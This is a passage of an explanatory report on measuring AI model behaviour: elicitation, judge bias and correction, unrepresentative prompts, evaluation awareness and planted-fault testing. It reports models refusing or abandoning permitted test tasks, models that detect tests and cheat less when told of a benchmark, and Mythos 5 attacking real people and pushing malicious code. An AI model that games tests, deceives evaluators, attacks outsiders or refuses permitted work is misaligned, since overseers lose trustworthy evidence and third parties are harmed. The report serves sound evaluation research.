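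There is no good general formula for how much engineering is enough. METR (2024) called for as much elicitation as possible, but described its guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The break-even calculation for rare failures is also hard to apply here. A $4,000 week of engineering costs the same as 400 hacking runs at $10 each, but if a tool is broken, no number of extra runs can substitute for fixing it.

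Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 30%. If the results of any two prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring prompt will typically score about 9 percentage points too high. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns of such overfitting and asks testers to record every change they make, the reason for it and its effect.

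### Reading transcripts to find out why runs failed

A transcript is the full record of a run, including the instructions, the model's comments, its actions and their results. In a case study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. Researchers first read a sample of failed runs, then used keyword searches and a language model to look more widely for the problems they had found.

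One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It used the answer-submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, often to submit an apology for not helping. Three other models tended to stop partway through and write long messages declaring the task impossible or requesting help from an absent user. AISI uses the term *spurious failure* for a failure that would disappear with slightly more elicitation effort.

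The table sets out what a tester can reasonably infer from different kinds of failed run.

| What the transcript shows | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Safeguards | Another prompt, or access with safeguards off |
| A tool crashes, or the judge rejects a right answer | Faulty test | Repair it and run or score again |
| The model gives up early or asks for help | Instructions or scaffold | Tell it that it is working alone and should continue |
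| The model is still making progress at the limit | Budget | A longer run |
| The model repeats failed steps until the limit | Poor strategy | A fresh run or a different scaffold |
| The model tries sensible approaches but gets a key step wrong each time | Ability | A few more varied attempts, then stop |

These are only clues, and an evaluator can check one by making the change it suggests and running the task again. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. McFadyen and colleagues found that when the model got no feedback, at least 92% of unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. Those runs probably would not have succeeded with more tokens alone.

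Successful runs need reading too, especially when the conclusion depends on one of them. METR used a language model to scan all its runs for cheating, and a person reviewed the ones it flagged.

### A single score or a curve

Testing two models at only one token budget can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose model A solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 45% with 50 million, while model B solves 35% and 60%. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens will report that A is more capable.

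According to METR's review, a single score is adequate when extra spending barely changes it. If the score keeps rising, a tester can report the whole curve of score against spending or a summary of it, such as the cost of reaching a fixed score. METR's *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same amount of money. It suits tasks where agents do better with small budgets and people do better with large ones, but it has no finite value if the agent matches or beats the person at every budget.

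The runs at the largest budget can supply the whole curve. A tester who makes 50 runs of up to 50 million tokens can count how many had succeeded by 1 million tokens, by 5 million and so on. METR points out that these counts match the results of separate runs at each budget only if the agent doesn't plan around its limit. An agent that knows it has 1 million tokens may take a quicker approach. A few runs with a smaller limit stated in the prompt would show whether this changes the results.

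### When to stop trying

One reason to stop raising the token budget is that the score has stopped rising much. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the score rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget, which works out to less than 0.3 points for that doubling. With five runs at each of 100 tasks, it takes two successes in the second half of the budget to exceed that threshold. With five runs at each of the 12 FrontierMath problems, a single late success amounts to growth of 5.5 points per tenfold increase, so a flat curve from so few runs is weak evidence that the model has reached its limit.

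The cost per success gives another stopping point. Irregular proposed calculating it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. Suppose that with a limit of 10 million tokens, a run costs $2 on average and 4% of runs succeed, so each success costs $50. If a run costs $10 and 25% succeed at 50 million tokens, each success costs $40. If a run costs $19 and 28% succeed at 100 million, each success costs $68. The 50-million-token limit has the lowest cost per success, but the success rate is still rising beyond it, and an attacker who badly wants one particular success might pay $68.

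How much effort is enough therefore depends on whose use of the model the tester is worried about. AISI's protocol recommends considering the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different kinds of attacker. To represent a lone amateur, it may be fair to test with a standard scaffold and a few hundred dollars per task. To represent a well-funded criminal group, the tester would need specialist tools, much larger budgets and many more runs.

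Testers can reasonably stop when their budget and tools match those of the most capable attacker under consideration, the transcripts show no spurious failures, and their last few attempts to improve the model's performance haven't helped on fresh tasks. They can then report, for example, that the model never succeeded in 100 runs of up to 50 million tokens with a stated set of tools. That finding will become outdated even if the model never changes, because falling token prices will let more attackers afford longer runs.

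## Which errors remain however many responses are collected?

More responses bring an estimate closer to the number that the test would give if it ran forever. That number can still differ from the rate the tester wants to know, for example because the judge marks too harshly or the prompts are too easy. This difference, called *bias*, stays the same however many responses the tester collects.

Chance error averages zero over many repeated tests, so its square and the square of the bias simply add:

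total error = √(standard error² + bias²).

Suppose a model's true pass rate is 80% and the test has a bias of 2 points. With *n* responses, the standard error is about 40/√*n* points. It falls to 2 points at 400 responses, and with more responses the bias is the larger error.

| Responses | Standard error | Bias | Total error | 95% intervals that contain the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 2 points | 4.5 points | 92% |
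| 400 | 2.0 points | 2 points | 2.8 points | 83% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 point | 2 points | 2.2 points | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 2 points | 2.0 points | 0.1% |

If a test is biased, extra responses narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value, so the interval from a very large test will almost certainly exclude the true value. Halving the bias of the 400-response test would reduce its total error to 2.2 points, the same result as adding 1,200 responses.

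An unusual prompt template or tools too weak to bring out what the model can do can cause a bias like this. Mistakes by the judge, unrealistic prompts and a model that recognises the test can cause much larger biases.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss a real failure or wrongly flag a good response, so

measured failure rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good responses flagged.

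Suppose 0.1% of a model's responses are failures, and the judge catches 95% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good responses. Among 100,000 responses, it flags 95 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good responses. The measured failure rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Measured/true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 10.9 |
| 1% | 1.94% | 1.9 |
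| 16.7% | 16.7% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 48% | 0.96 |

If this judge were tested on a model that fails one time in six, its missed failures and false alarms would cancel out, and it would seem unbiased. A tester who then used it on a much safer model would get a badly wrong failure rate.

### Correcting the judge with human checks

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. If a model's true pass rate is 80%, this judge will pass 78% of its responses (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), which is 2 points too low. If the true rate is 20%, the judge will pass 42%, which is 22 points too high.

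A tester who knows how the judge treats good and bad responses can run the calculation backwards:

true pass rate = (measured rate − share of bad responses passed)/(share of good responses passed − share of bad responses passed).

For the first model, that gives (0.78 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 80%. The tester estimates the two shares from a subset of responses that people have also scored. Lee and colleagues' interval allows for chance error in both this subset and the main test. In their simulations, it contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals from the uncorrected scores almost never did, except at a few true rates.

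*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to use the human scores:

estimate = judge's average on all responses + average of (human score − judge's score) in the subset.

If the judge passes 78% of 1,000 responses, and people pass 2 percentage points more than the judge does on a random subset of 200, the corrected estimate is 80%. A refinement gives the judge's scores less weight when they correlate weakly with the human scores. Arawjo uses this version in evalstats, a free Python package presented in September 2026.

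The table compares the methods for this example. For Lee and colleagues' correction, it assumes that people scored 100 good and 100 bad responses.

| Method | Bias | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 responses | −2 points | 1.3 points | ±2.6 points |
| People alone, 200 responses | None | 2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| Lee and colleagues' correction | Almost none | 4.8 points | ±9.4 points |
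| Prediction-powered inference | Almost none | 2.4 points | ±4.7 points |

Both corrections widen the judge's interval considerably, and Lee and colleagues' correction makes it wider than the interval from the 200 human scores alone. Scoring more responses with the judge would barely narrow either corrected interval, because most of the remaining error comes from having so few human scores.

Arawjo gives a formula for how much the judge adds:

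effective human scores = human scores/(1 − squared correlation × (1 − human scores/all responses)).

The squared correlation between human and judge scores is 0.34 in this example, so the 200 human scores combined with the judge's scores are about as informative as 273 human scores alone. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The tester should have people score at least 30 randomly chosen responses for each model. The tester should not use those responses to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is.

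Prediction-powered inference also needs the human-scored responses to have the same true pass rate as the rest. If they came from an older, weaker model, the estimate would be biased. Lee and colleagues' correction avoids this problem as long as the judge's error rates on good and on bad responses are the same for both models. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's accuracy may change from one model to another. If it differs between the human-scored responses and the test responses, the paper's proposed checks won't detect the resulting bias.

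### Why high agreement is not enough

Testers often show that a judge agrees well with people and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo showed how this can mislead, using 860 student essays on four topics that a panel of six language models scored. The panel's agreement with human raters on a random sample was 0.66, where 1 is perfect, a level conventionally called "substantial". The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the essays did not (*p* = 0.47).

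The panel had scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and essays on another 0.06 points too low, on a scale from 1 to 5. Errors this small hardly affect agreement on individual essays, but with hundreds of essays they can produce a significant result, and adding more essays would make that false result look stronger. After correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference disappeared (*p* = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples, it led to a false finding 3.7% of the time.

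The same thing can happen when a tester compares two models. If one writes longer responses and the judge favours length, the bias won't cancel out in the comparison.

### Rare failures need a different check

Neither correction works well when the true failure rate is 0.1%. Lee and colleagues' method subtracts the false alarm rate of 1% from a measured rate of 1.09%, so a small error in the false alarm rate can greatly change the result. If the tester estimated the false alarm rate at 0.9%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If they estimated it at 1.1%, the result would be below zero. To measure the failure rate to within about 10%, people would need to score more than a million good responses, compared with only 100,000 responses if they didn't use a judge.

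Prediction-powered inference would hardly improve on human scoring either, since the squared correlation is only 0.08. Lee and colleagues calculated when their correction beats human scoring alone, assuming unlimited judged responses. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad responses helps only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. One that is right 99% of the time helps only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%.

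For rare failures, it is better to have people check every response the judge flags. In the example, they would read 1,094 of the 100,000 responses and could remove all the false alarms, but the five failures the judge missed would remain among the other 98,906. If people read 1,000 of those at random and found no failures, they could conclude from the 3/*n* rule only that fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged responses were failures. That limit is three times the true failure rate.

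Anthropic searched in two stages for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic had already found three incidents in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, but that search had overlooked a set of tests with internet access, and one of those tests contained a fourth incident. Anthropic could not have found it by reviewing the 141,000 transcripts more carefully.

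### Prompts that don't resemble real use

Suppose a model fails in 1% of short conversations and 10% of long ones. If long conversations make up 10% of the test but 40% of real use, the measured failure rate will approach 1.9% as more responses are collected, but users will experience a rate of 4.6%. The tester can correct this by weighting each failure rate by how common that type of conversation is in real use. Weighting can't correct for a kind of conversation that is missing from the test. Forecasts from small tests can miss the worst failures for the same reason.

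Drawing prompts at random from real usage gives the test the right mix of topics, languages, lengths and typing errors without anyone listing them. A less direct approach is to write prompts based on how people behave, as AISI did for RealityTest. This benchmark tests whether AI systems disclose what they are, in five languages and in both text and speech.

Real prompts become less representative when the model or its users change. A stored conversation contains the old model's replies, and the user might have written different messages in response to a new model. People may also give a more capable model harder tasks. A model that hasn't been released has no usage of its own to sample.

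Some real conversations are useful for finding failures but not for estimating their rate. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes scenarios that began with real user sessions, some of which had previously led to worrying behaviour. A failure rate measured on those sessions would probably be much higher than the rate in ordinary use.

### When the model suspects a test

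*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said its newer models can often do this. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the measured rate will be biased even if the judge is perfect and the prompts are realistic.

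Hubinger argued in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that a model that recognises a test can adjust its answers, so the tester needs some independent reason to believe that it isn't gaming the test. He expected models to have the advantage, because recognising an artificial situation is easier than creating one that looks real. Training a model on the task first makes it harder for the model to hide its ability, but this doesn't help test what the model would do by default, because the training changes that behaviour.

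In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the finding, states that the figure comes from a single pre-release test.

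The possibility of a test came up 96% of the time, but this doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test or behaved any differently. There is also no comparable figure for real use. If the model raises the possibility just as often when it works for customers, its measured failure rate could still be accurate.

But the finding makes a result with no failures harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives 3,000 responses without a failure, and in 96% of them it writes that it might be in a test. At most 120 responses then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and there may be fewer, since a model can suspect one without writing it down. With 120 responses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.5%, compared with 0.1% for all 3,000.

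cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes the same distinction between noticing a test and acting on it. Anthropic had examined Mythos 5.2's internal state during its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found evidence linking awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

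In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

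Even the 34% may be lower than the rate in real use, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line. If it suspected one in half of those runs and cheated in 7% of that half, it must have cheated in 61% of the other half.

Suspicion that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even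 when the model says it believes nothing is real.

So a tester can't assume that the measured failure rate is too low, or that a better score means a better model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they recognised the test.

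Running the same task with and without clues that it is a test helps to separate these explanations. An effect as large as the one peralice found takes only about 31 runs of each version to detect with 80% power, but a rise in failures from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 runs of each. The comparison measures only the effect of the clues that the tester thought to add or remove.

### Testing the test on planted faults

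A tester can also check what an evaluation would miss by planting known faults. Programmers do this with mutation testing, in which they deliberately put errors into a program and count how many their tests catch. A developer could similarly train copies of a language model to have a particular fault, such as flattering users in 5%, 10% or 50% of responses, and measure how often the evaluation detects it. The results would show the weakest version of the fault that the evaluation can reliably detect.

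Passing an evaluation is stronger evidence that a model lacks a fault when the evaluation catches more of the models that have it. Suppose 10% of models have a certain fault, and the evaluation never flags a model without it. If the evaluation catches 60% of faulty models, a model that passes has a 4.3% chance of having the fault. If it catches 99%, the chance is 0.1%.

Measuring what share of faulty models an evaluation catches takes many faulty models, not many responses from one. If an evaluation catches 18 of 20, the Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 70% to 97%. Training 20 faulty versions of a leading model is expensive. Calibrating a judge is much cheaper because each planted fault is only one response. If a judge catches all of 60 known failures, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of failures like those.

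A test that catches planted faults may still miss others, because developers can plant only the faults they think of, and a fault created by brief extra training may be more obvious than one that arises naturally. A copy trained to flatter users will probably flatter the tester too, so catching it is little evidence that the test would catch a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. The developer could train a copy to hide its fault during tests, but that copy would respond to the clues the developer chose, and another model might respond to different ones.
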